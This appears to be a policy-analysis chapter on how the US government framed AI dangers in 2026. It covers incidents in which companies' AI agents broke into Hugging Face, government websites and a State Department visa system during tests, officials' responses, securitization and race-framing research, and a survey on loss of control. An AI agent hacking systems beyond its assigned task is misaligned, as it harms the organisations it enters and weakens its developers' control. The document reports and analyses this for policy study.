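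Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took a more favorable view. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff. Klare, writing three months later, thought that the memorandum and the June order together showed a "more cautious, custodial stance", partly because AI models had circumvented the limits set for them. Both documents do contain more checks than the administration's first orders on AI. But the strictest terms in NSPM-11 apply to companies, and although it includes a requirement for models that go wrong by themselves, no test for this has been published so far.

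## How the government described breaches by American AI agents in 2026

Five weeks after President Trump signed NSPM-11, an American company was testing its AI agents when they broke into another American company. Officials who spoke about this and similar incidents mostly blamed the companies for failing to control their products. Few said that people had lost control of AI, a risk the government wrote about mainly in voluntary documents.

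In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also entered the systems of real organizations during tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites and that OpenAI had paused training its latest models. No hostile government or criminal directed these agents, so the incidents all fit the own-system hazard frame.

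### Policy aimed at attackers

The policy already in place that summer was mostly about people who might misuse AI. In the executive order of 2 June, the White House sought to strengthen cyber defenses against "external threats" and protect American technology from "foreign adversaries". To carry out part of the order, it created a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws that advanced models find. Officials worried that "bad actors" would use such models to exploit the flaws, according to OODA Loop's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

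The group can also help prevent accidents, since fixing a flaw keeps out stray agents as well as criminals. But officials had treated hacking ability as a danger in the wrong hands, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were run by their own developer.

The White House also had a chance to respond to the breaches in its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that it reviewed a draft in early August with Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed breaches by their own models. The White House keeps the framework private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breaches changed it.

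### How officials classified the incidents

Most officials never chose a formal label for what had happened, so the table infers one from their public remarks and actions.

| Who | Kind of problem | Remedy they emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Exaggerated warnings | Voluntary promises by companies |
| Jay Clayton, DNI | Security failure by a company | Prompt reports to the government; repairs |
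| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | Security failure by a company | A system of early warnings |
| Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office | Unsafe product | Audits and existing liability law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection | Investigation |
| Justice Department | Crime and national security threat | Prosecution of misuse |
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency, with NIST and the NSA | Loss of control | Monitoring, shutdown and containment |
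| Democrats in Congress | Gap in the law | Legislation |

Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about loss of control and asked companies to pace the development of new models, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns. On 29 September, he also ordered agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". He had first proposed it to allay industry leaders' concerns about risk, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

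Clayton, who became DNI in the summer of 2026, accepted that the incidents were serious. On 17 October, he said of AI systems that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer.

His example was a case at the State Department, where Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through its website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the organizations affected, "patch their systems" and prevent it from happening again.

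Treating this as a security failure makes some sense. If a company connects a test to the open internet by mistake, better separation between the two would prevent the harm whatever the model tries to do. But patching a visa website protects only that website. If the model tends to pursue its task by any route it can find, it may find another route elsewhere, and the developer would have to change the model or limit what it can reach. Clayton's view that companies are responsible doesn't settle whether they know how to do that.

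MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that, in a CNBC interview on 12 October, Kupor told companies to take their legal duties seriously if they believe they are releasing harmful products they cannot control. He cited product-liability and corporate-responsibility law, and said the government would not just wait for companies to vouch for their own work.

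Product-liability law mostly lets injured people sue after the harm is done, so it suits a case like Hugging Face, where the victim is known, better than one where a model has not yet harmed anyone. Kupor also used the phrase "magical kill switch" to say that slowing American development would not stop adversaries from advancing. His remark was about competition with adversaries, not about shutting down an AI system.

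An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was investigating AI companies across the industry. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it.

In a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice Department created a task force to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct". According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. The department announced the task force on 5 November.

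The memorandum's reference to companies could cover a developer that illegally hid a breach. It is a much poorer fit for a developer whose agents broke into a network without anyone intending it. The Justice Department wrote the memorandum three months after the Hugging Face attack, but the memorandum's stated purpose still assumes that someone is misusing AI.

CISA, NIST and the NSA jointly published the ten voluntary practices on incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine human oversight. This is the only response in the table that is clearly about loss of control.

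Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Democrats focused on the lack of binding rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that Trump's new task force on AI lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered if it would lead to real protections or serve as public relations. Government Executive reported after the November elections that Democrats will control Congress in 2027, so they will be able to call hearings and advance bills, though Trump could veto any they pass.

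### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Four of the six companies had disclosed breaches by their own models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which the companies promised four layers of control:

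1. Internal controls will monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
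4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors.

The promise about hacking is a more direct acknowledgment of danger from American models than anything in NSPM-11, because it concerns the companies' own systems and applies even when no enemy is involved. The signers also committed to monitoring alignment and ensuring that their technology "behaves as intended", which is close to a promise to prevent misalignment.

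The word "unintended" matters because companies deliberately ask models to hack practice networks during tests. The danger begins when a model moves on to a real network. The companies did not explain how they would keep practice networks separate from real ones.

The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about a breach. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with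 AI companies over regulating them.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a light approach that Trump called "self-policing". The firm contrasts it with the June order. Both are voluntary, but the order lets the government examine a model before release, while the Accord leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire.

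The companies wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The promises might have some legal effect before any such rules exist. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and it could try to make the same claim against a company that publicly committed to these controls and never built them. Nobody has tested that theory on the Accord.

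### The dialogue with China

Four days before the Accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and in its 26 September statement China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

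An incident channel is most useful when neither government intended the harm. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital or power company during a test, Chinese officials would probably suspect the NSA or the CIA first. An early message could help prevent retaliation if Washington knew about the breach and Beijing believed the explanation. Washington might not know, because no federal rule requires developers to report a breach immediately. Beijing would also have reason to doubt a denial, because the US government spies on China.

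The two governments could also use the channel to discuss deliberate attacks, such as a criminal group in one country using AI against the other. Its creation shows that both see a need to talk about AI incidents, but it is weaker evidence that either admits its own systems could go out of control.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and named Clayton to lead it. In a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he said the group's purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The post does not mention the breaches. Clayton similarly said of the new job that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries.

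The group's charter, which Politico obtained, deals more directly with danger. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the group must recommend ways for government and companies to prepare for threats to the homeland. It must also report on threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. Its subjects include banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply.

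Clayton's three vice chairs are Kupor, Michael and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. The NSA and the health department are among the members. The force held its first meeting on 15 October and divided up its work.

| Work | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Michael | Design a way for AI companies to warn the government |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Protect essential services |
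| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| Implementation of the Accord | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | See that companies carry out their promises |
| Risk study | David Sacks, with the President's science advisers | Study cyber, biological and "model control" risks |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, a Reuters story, lists the three committees and names Sacks as leader of the study. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the study will cover "model control and accountability", and the early warnings will cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. The White House account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

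The study's three subjects will be cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", a phrase close to the language of AI safety research. The White House has not explained what "model control" covers. The science advisers could examine whether companies can stop their own agents, or they could consider only who is liable when an agent does damage.

### What the force can do

The Super Intelligence Force can coordinate agencies, question companies that agree to talk, and make recommendations. No public account mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, demand documents, fine a company or delay a model. Clayton told CNBC that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, which already have their own powers. The Justice Department's main link to Clayton's group will be its new task force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

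The force is also temporary. Its 120-day term runs from 15 October to 12 February 2027, although the charter allows White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles to extend it or move the force's work to another agency. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force's four leaders warned AI companies before its first meeting that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The leaders did not announce a penalty, and the force cannot impose one itself.

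According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, citing Deutsche Welle, the charter allows the group to consider a law requiring laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. Clayton said on 17 October that mandatory reporting was under consideration. If the law covered only successful intrusions, the government might not hear about an agent that tried to break out and failed, which could be the more useful warning.

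### Does an intelligence chief now oversee AI companies?

As DNI, Clayton coordinates agencies that face legal limits on gathering information about American companies. He also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy as chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, a change that DiMolfetta (2026) emphasizes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Trump can give the DNI this extra job, but the appointment does not let the CIA or NSA spy on an American developer or make the DNI's office a regulator.

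Clayton's informal influence is greater. When he described telling Anthropic to help the organizations its agents had affected, he cited no law requiring it to obey, but the company had strong reasons to cooperate. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk earlier that year, and the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's technology chief are both Clayton's deputies on the force. The group's requests are therefore hard for a company to refuse, even when refusing is legal.

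An agent that escapes into a foreign network or a government system can look like a spy. Having an intelligence chief in charge helps because the intelligence agencies are best placed to find out whether a spy was involved. Clayton also formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he has cited its risk-management methods and the Federal Reserve's as models for AI.

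The arrangement also harms civil liberties, because a report on a misbehaving chatbot might include users' conversations or a company's internal messages. Intelligence agencies are allowed to accept what a company volunteers, but a report required by law is not voluntary. Congress could avoid the problem by sending the reports to a civilian agency and letting intelligence officers see only those with a foreign connection.

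The obvious civilian choice is CAISSI, formerly called CAISI. But choosing it would not settle the question of independence, because a White House office has asked CAISSI's staff to report to that office informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Speeches and formal documents

Hazards from American AI systems have entered formal documents as well as speeches, but so far mainly documents that bind nobody outside the government.

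| Document | Date (2026) | Main source of danger | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order on AI security | 2 June | Outside attackers and foreign adversaries | Agencies |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Faults and dangerous abilities in the companies' own models | Nobody by law |
| Justice Department memorandum | 13 October | Misuse by states, criminals and companies | The department's staff |
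| White House account of the force's first meeting | 15 October | Cyber, biological and model control risks | Nobody |
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | October | Agents that act without instruction | Nobody by law |

The two binding texts are weak evidence that the government deliberately kept accidents out of its orders. Trump signed the June order before the breaches became known. The Justice Department's memorandum came after them, but prosecutors would be expected to write about crime.

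The two executive orders Trump issued on the day of the Accord are better evidence of his priorities. One dealt with the name "super intelligence" and the other with a government website, and neither required a company or an agency to prevent another breach.

The breaches changed what officials wrote in voluntary texts. Before July, the White House documents on frontier models treated hacking mainly as something people would do with AI. By October, three federal bodies had published advice on agents that hack without instruction, and the President had signed a text in which companies promised to prevent such hacking.

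Clayton must soon decide how far the intelligence agencies should follow. The law requires him to send Congress the next Annual Threat Assessment by 1 February 2027, eleven days before the force's 120 days end. Companies have already disclosed the main incidents, so the agencies could describe them without spying on any American company. If the assessment includes them, it will be the first since at least 2023 to identify American AI systems as a source of danger.

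## Studies of security language in US AI policy

Counting frames shows which dangers officials wrote about, but not what effect their wording has. Securitization, a theory from international relations, addresses that effect. Several research teams have also studied how writers describe AI as a contest between nations. The argument that race language weakens caution is better developed than the evidence for it. A 2026 survey found that national security practitioners worry about several dangers that the official documents mention briefly or leave out.

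### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone in authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and persuades others that ordinary rules are too slow to deal with it.

An analyst who uses the theory asks four questions:

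- Who is speaking? It is usually a government leader, though a company or campaign group can also make the claim.
- What does the speaker say is under threat? The theory calls this the referent object. It could be a state, an economy or the whole human species.
- Which audience has to accept the claim? This might be a legislature, the public or an ally.
- What exceptional measures does the speaker want? Examples include secrecy, emergency spending and the suspension of a rule.

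If a minister calls a port strike a threat to the nation's survival and asks parliament to let the army unload the ships, the speech is a securitizing move. The minister has securitized the strike only if parliament agrees; otherwise it remains a labor dispute.

A government can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, so analysts can call a passage securitizing without deciding whether the threat is real. The threat also doesn't have to come from an enemy, since the 1998 book covers environmental dangers as well as military ones. Officials could in principle securitize the loss of control of an American model just as they securitize China's progress in AI.

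The three authors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because emergency measures cut debate short. Later scholars, such as Thierry Balzacq, have criticized the theory for being vague about the audience, a weakness that matters for documents officials write mainly for other officials.

### One sentence from the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, quote this as typical of an administration that puts adopting AI ahead of restricting it.

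The speaker heads the Pentagon and is giving an order to his own department. Few people have more authority to declare something a military danger.

The sentence does not specify what is under threat. The rest of the strategy treats military AI as a race, so the threat is presumably to the armed forces' ability to win a war. The theory strictly requires a threat to national survival, although a defense secretary could easily argue that survival depends on that ability.

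The audience is harder to identify. Hegseth needs to persuade Congress, which pays for the projects and writes the laws he cannot waive, and the AI companies that supply the models. He doesn't need to persuade his staff, who have to follow orders.

The exceptional measures are explicit: a wartime standard for weighing risks, and a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements.

The move has succeeded only in part. It changed the rules inside the Department, but the board still cannot waive the tests that Congress requires. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on the use of its models, and the Pentagon responded with another unusual measure, the supply chain risk designation. Two courts have disagreed over that designation.

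Hegseth named two dangers but securitized only one, presenting delay as an emergency and imperfect alignment, if he meant the term technically, as an acceptable risk. An official with the opposite priorities could have said the reverse and called for equally exceptional measures, such as a halt to deployment. The Biden White House did not go that far in NSM-25. It handled hazards from AI with voluntary tests, yearly reports and written waivers, all ordinary administrative tools.

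### Counting race language in the press

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published two quantitative studies of how journalists write about AI. For one of them, *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs.

The researchers looked for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, such as governments or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted. They then sorted the uses by whether they were meant to call for a change, explain the state of the world, or criticize the frame itself.

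The number of articles using the race frame grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain events, although a growing share criticized it or used it to call for action. In the United States, the people most often associated with using it to call for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. This last finding is the most relevant to official documents because it identifies the department as one of the places where people used race language to argue for new policy.

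Three outlets, two of them with specialist readers, are weak evidence about the wider press. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) therefore used 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They labeled a sample of 10,000 articles by hand, then used what they learned to write automatic searches. They counted an article as using the competition frame if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "superiority".

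They compared it with three other frames: "killer robots" for weapons that choose targets without supervision, "world without work" for machines that replace workers, and "economic gold rush" for AI as a source of wealth.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
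| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2020, the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. But only 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four frames. Much of the rest was business news.

"Killer robots" is the only one of the four frames in which the machine itself may be the danger, and it became the rarest. It only roughly matches the own-system hazard frame, because many of these articles are about whether to ban a type of weapon, whoever owns it. The search terms also included "human control" and "existential risk", so an article about an AI system escaping its developers could have counted.

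In both CSET studies, the competition frame's share peaked in 2015. It then declined in the three outlets of the first study, while in the larger collection it fell at first and then leveled off. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that foreign policy writers had hardened their language by 2015 and that general newspapers picked it up from them. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the press was reacting to events, such as China's 2017 announcement of its plan to lead the world in AI.

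The larger study has two weaknesses as evidence about governments. First, the competition it covers is often commercial. Articles with the competition frame mentioned Google more than any other organization, and PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses. Second, keyword searches miss descriptions of a race that use other words. The 2026 threat assessment's sentence about China's aim to "displace the U.S. as the global AI leader" contains none of the study's example terms.

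Neither count covers government documents, and both end by 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so they can't be used to check tallies of the documents from 2023 to 2026. Passages about an AI race make up four of the nine AI paragraphs in the 2026 threat assessment, compared with 1.3 percent of newspaper articles on AI in 2020. These shares aren't comparable, because newspapers also publish earnings reports and product reviews, which don't belong in a threat assessment.

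Searches for frames also have trouble with what writers leave out. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a way to analyze metaphors in AI policy debates that identifies "notably absent" frames as well as those present. A frame's absence is informative only if the author could reasonably have used it. Finding no mention of own-system hazards is informative in a threat assessment that discusses laboratory accidents in other fields, but it would mean little in a report on chip exports. Stone also suggests using large language models to apply the method to more text, which would make it practical to cover every congressional hearing on AI. Researchers would have to check the results by hand, since documents often describe hazards without using any standard vocabulary.

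### Arms race or innovation race?

Researchers in Germany have studied the government strategies themselves, mostly by analyzing the story each one tells. In *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) examined official documents on AI from the United States, China and the European Union, and interviewed experts. No agreed list of such documents exists, so they chose texts for their relevance, and another team might have chosen differently.

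They coded each text for three parts of a story:

- The setting is the author's view of the world (confrontational, competitive or cooperative) and of AI (hopeful or worried, mainly economic or mainly about security).
- The protagonists are the other powers, with the motives and behavior that the text gives them.
- The plot is what the author's government wants from AI and how it plans to get it.

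To make the coding consistent, all three authors read the same three documents, compared their results and revised the categories, then repeated this with more documents before coding the whole collection. Explicit references to the United States, China or the EU were rare, so they also coded general words such as "competitors" and inferred from context who was meant. This makes sense for documents like NSM-25, whose public text never names China.

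The method can record a hazard that involves no enemy, because a text can present AI itself as dangerous when it describes the setting. It is less suited to the supplier frame, because the protagonists are rival powers and an American company that switches off a model the Pentagon depends on has no obvious place in the story.

Some of the same researchers concluded in 2025 that "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition. According to *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, an account by PEASEC, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, they found that the competition falls between an arms race and an ordinary commercial race. Governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security, and their motives combine economic and security interests with a desire for status. Governments rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders.

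In *AI for border control*, Schmid and Mahlberg list four dimensions that distinguish what they call a "geopolitical innovation race" from the other two kinds of race. The questions and examples in this table illustrate each dimension.

| Dimension | Question | In an arms race | In an innovation race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-off structure | Can both sides gain? | One side's gain is the other's loss | A rival's invention can help everyone |
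| Actor networks | Who takes part? | Mostly governments and armed forces | Mostly companies and universities |
| Motivation | What do they want? | Security | Profit and knowledge |
| Social construction of technology | What do people take the technology to be? | A weapon | A product or a scientific tool |

The 2025 National Security Strategy fits the middle category fairly well. Trump lists other countries' adoption of American AI standards among the nation's core interests, although this is a commercial aim centered on companies.

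In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), a German article for a general audience, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) argue that the arms race metaphor distorts how AI develops. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues keep the term in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* but use it in the plural. They cover several areas of competition, including command systems, supply chains, alliances and the location of research centers.

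### The argument that race language does harm

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made the best-known case against race language in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race could do damage even if no race was under way, by encouraging developers and governments to cut corners on safety and by leading rivals to start one. It also follows from their argument that officials focused on a competitor will pay less attention to hazards that no competitor causes.

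In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper on recent American policy, ÓhÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build AI that surpasses humans. He worried that American claims about such a race could help start one.

#### Weaker caution

The first step has the clearest theoretical support. CSET cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

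Suppose two teams both have a capability of 0.5. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 scores −0.3. A rival that chooses 0.7 scores −0.2 and wins, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. The first team now has a reason to lower its safety level to 0.6.

How much risk teams take in the model depends on enmity, which is how bad each team thinks it would be for the other to win. A team with zero enmity is just as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, so it has no reason to take risks. At maximum enmity, a team considers losing as bad as disaster, and almost any gamble looks worthwhile.

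Race language can raise enmity, meaning how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be. In the race model, an official who hears that a Chinese victory would be ruinous should accept a riskier American system. But the model assumes that safety always slows development. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, disputed this, arguing that tests let agencies adopt AI faster. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas CAISI's evaluations show American and Chinese developers releasing one AI model after another, with a gap of some months between the two groups.

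Evidence from real governments is weaker. Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment in a document that calls military AI a race, which is consistent with the argument. But he may have wanted faster adoption for other reasons and chosen the race language to match. CSET wrote only that the perception of an arms race "could" lead great powers to neglect safety.

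#### A self-fulfilling race

According to Lambach and colleagues, governments often watch and respond to what other governments do about AI, so one country's claim that it is in a race can become another's reason to join. The missed opportunities for cooperation that PEASEC reports are consistent with this, but they would also be expected if the rivalry had come first and the language had followed.

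Despite years of race language, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, although they could not agree on its name. The announcement counts against a strong version of the claim.

#### Hazards without an enemy

The documents offer mixed evidence for the third step. The AI race is the most common danger in NSM-25, yet the section on managing risks has the most deadlines, so race language and attention to accidents can coexist in one document. The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment had fewer race passages than the 2024 assessment but still dropped the hazards the earlier one had included.

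Competition can change the reasons that officials give for safety work, and therefore which work they choose. In the Action Plan, the White House justified research on controlling AI mainly by its military value. On that reasoning, there would be a weaker case for funding research on hazards that matter little to military competition, such as chatbots that encourage their users' delusions.

### Replies to the argument

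The simplest reply is that the rivalry exists, and officials who left it out of their documents would be misleading Congress. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“*, conclude that competition over AI is clearly visible, though it is not a classic arms race. Later figures support this conclusion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly review of the field, which puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

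That reply answers people who deny that the two countries compete, but ÓhÉigeartaigh makes the narrower point that they can compete in chips, drones and exports without both heading for a single finish line. The phrase "win the race" suggests that the contest will end, and that the winner will then have time to be careful. The CAISI evaluations don't support that idea, because the lead they measure has to be renewed with every new model.

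In a collection of essays led by Harding (2026) at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, contributors from diplomacy, philanthropy, civil rights, national security and economics similarly question the zero-sum picture. Their essays are arguments rather than measurements, but they show that the objection has spread well beyond AI safety researchers.

A second, practical reply is that security language gets attention from presidents and committees, along with budgets and legal powers, and safety advocates can use it. They have begun to do so. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) analyzes a policy framework that opens with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. This danger can arise without an adversary. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published the analysis, wrote that this opening moves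 AI policy from consumer protection and competition "into the register of national security".

According to the same analysis, security language has a drawback because it gives the state most of the work of addressing AI risks and keeps established companies as its indispensable partners. A company that warns about its own technology in these terms may therefore gain influence as well as come under more oversight.

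Funding has also been unreliable. CAISI's main purpose in the Action Plan is to find national security risks, yet its budget is about $10 million a year. Treating AI as a security issue has led to secrecy more readily than to funding. The White House, for example, has not published its framework for testing frontier models. This fits the theory of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in which closed decisions are one of the exceptional measures that a security claim can justify.

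A third group of writers hopes to use the methods of national security without limiting them to enemies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) starts from a standard formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers actors, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in systems and institutions, and consequence is the harm that follows.

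The formula, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, helps to explain why threat documents leave out accidents. Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 0 to 10. A foreign service that tries to corrupt an American model's training data might score 6 × 5 × 7, or 210. An American AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network by itself might have the same consequence score and a higher vulnerability score. But if "threat" means a hostile actor, the agent's threat score is 0 and the result is 0 × 8 × 7, or zero, however much the hospital loses.

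The federation deals with this by allowing AI systems to count as threats. It writes that weak oversight of very autonomous AI could lead to a loss of control, which would make the system itself a threat. It also advises policymakers to ask, for every proposal, whether the relevant actor is a person, a person working with AI, or an AI system. The documents from 2023 to 2026 mostly describe the actor as a person, usually a foreign one.

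More than 300 people attended the workshops behind *Converging Risks*. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, paid for the project, so the attention given to loss of control at the workshops is not independent evidence that officials are interested in it.

### What practitioners worry about

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners on this question. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute and advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. It invited 350 people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people answered more than 70 questions, and 16 of those people did so in an interview. Each respondent could receive $150.

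Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The group includes retired generals, former National Security Council directors and intelligence leaders. At most a minority fit the paper's description of them as "the very people who write threat assessments", since 21 percent of those with government experience, about 20 people, had served in the intelligence community.

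The table compares some of their main concerns with the official documents.

| Concern | Share who put it in their top three | Who answered | Treatment in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% | All respondents | Prominent in NSM-25 and the Action Plan |
| Automated disinformation | 51% | All respondents | In the 2024 and 2025 threat assessments, but not the 2026 one |
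| People gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% | All respondents | Closest is the 2026 assessment's call for people to keep control of machines |
| Military decisions too fast for human command | 62% | All respondents | The 2026 assessment mentions faster decisions and an unexplained "risk of AI autonomy" |
| Wrong or ambiguous AI advice about nuclear weapons | 62% | 42 people who chose the nuclear section | Human role promised in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review; not in NSPM-11 |

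The practitioners, like the documents, describe hostile use of AI as the leading danger. They rank disinformation second, although the agencies' 2026 assessment omits AI's role in it. Foreign governments are usually the suspects in disinformation campaigns, so a reluctance to discuss American systems does not explain the omission.

The larger difference concerns unintended harm. Respondents to the nuclear section feared accidental use of nuclear weapons, for example after a false warning from an AI system in a crisis, more than a deliberate strike. Half of them found adding AI to nuclear command systems concerning, and 21 percent saw it as positive.

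Practitioners also consider a longer period than the threat assessments, which concentrate on the coming year. The practitioners' median forecast for AI that matches human abilities in every field was 2032. Some of the gap between their views and the assessments may therefore reflect different time frames rather than disagreement. The forecasts are rough. Seventeen respondents gave early, middle and late dates in an impossible order, and the researchers discarded their early and late dates.

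#### Loss of control

The survey asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Operating outside human control could mean anything from one agent escaping for an afternoon to a permanent loss of human authority, so respondents may have been estimating different events.

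The survey closed on 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so the respondents were not reacting to that news. A 33 percent estimate that looked high in June might look low after several companies disclosed that summer that their agents had entered real systems.

Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident that operators could, and 28 percent were somewhat confident. Nearly half said it depended entirely on how the operators had built the system.

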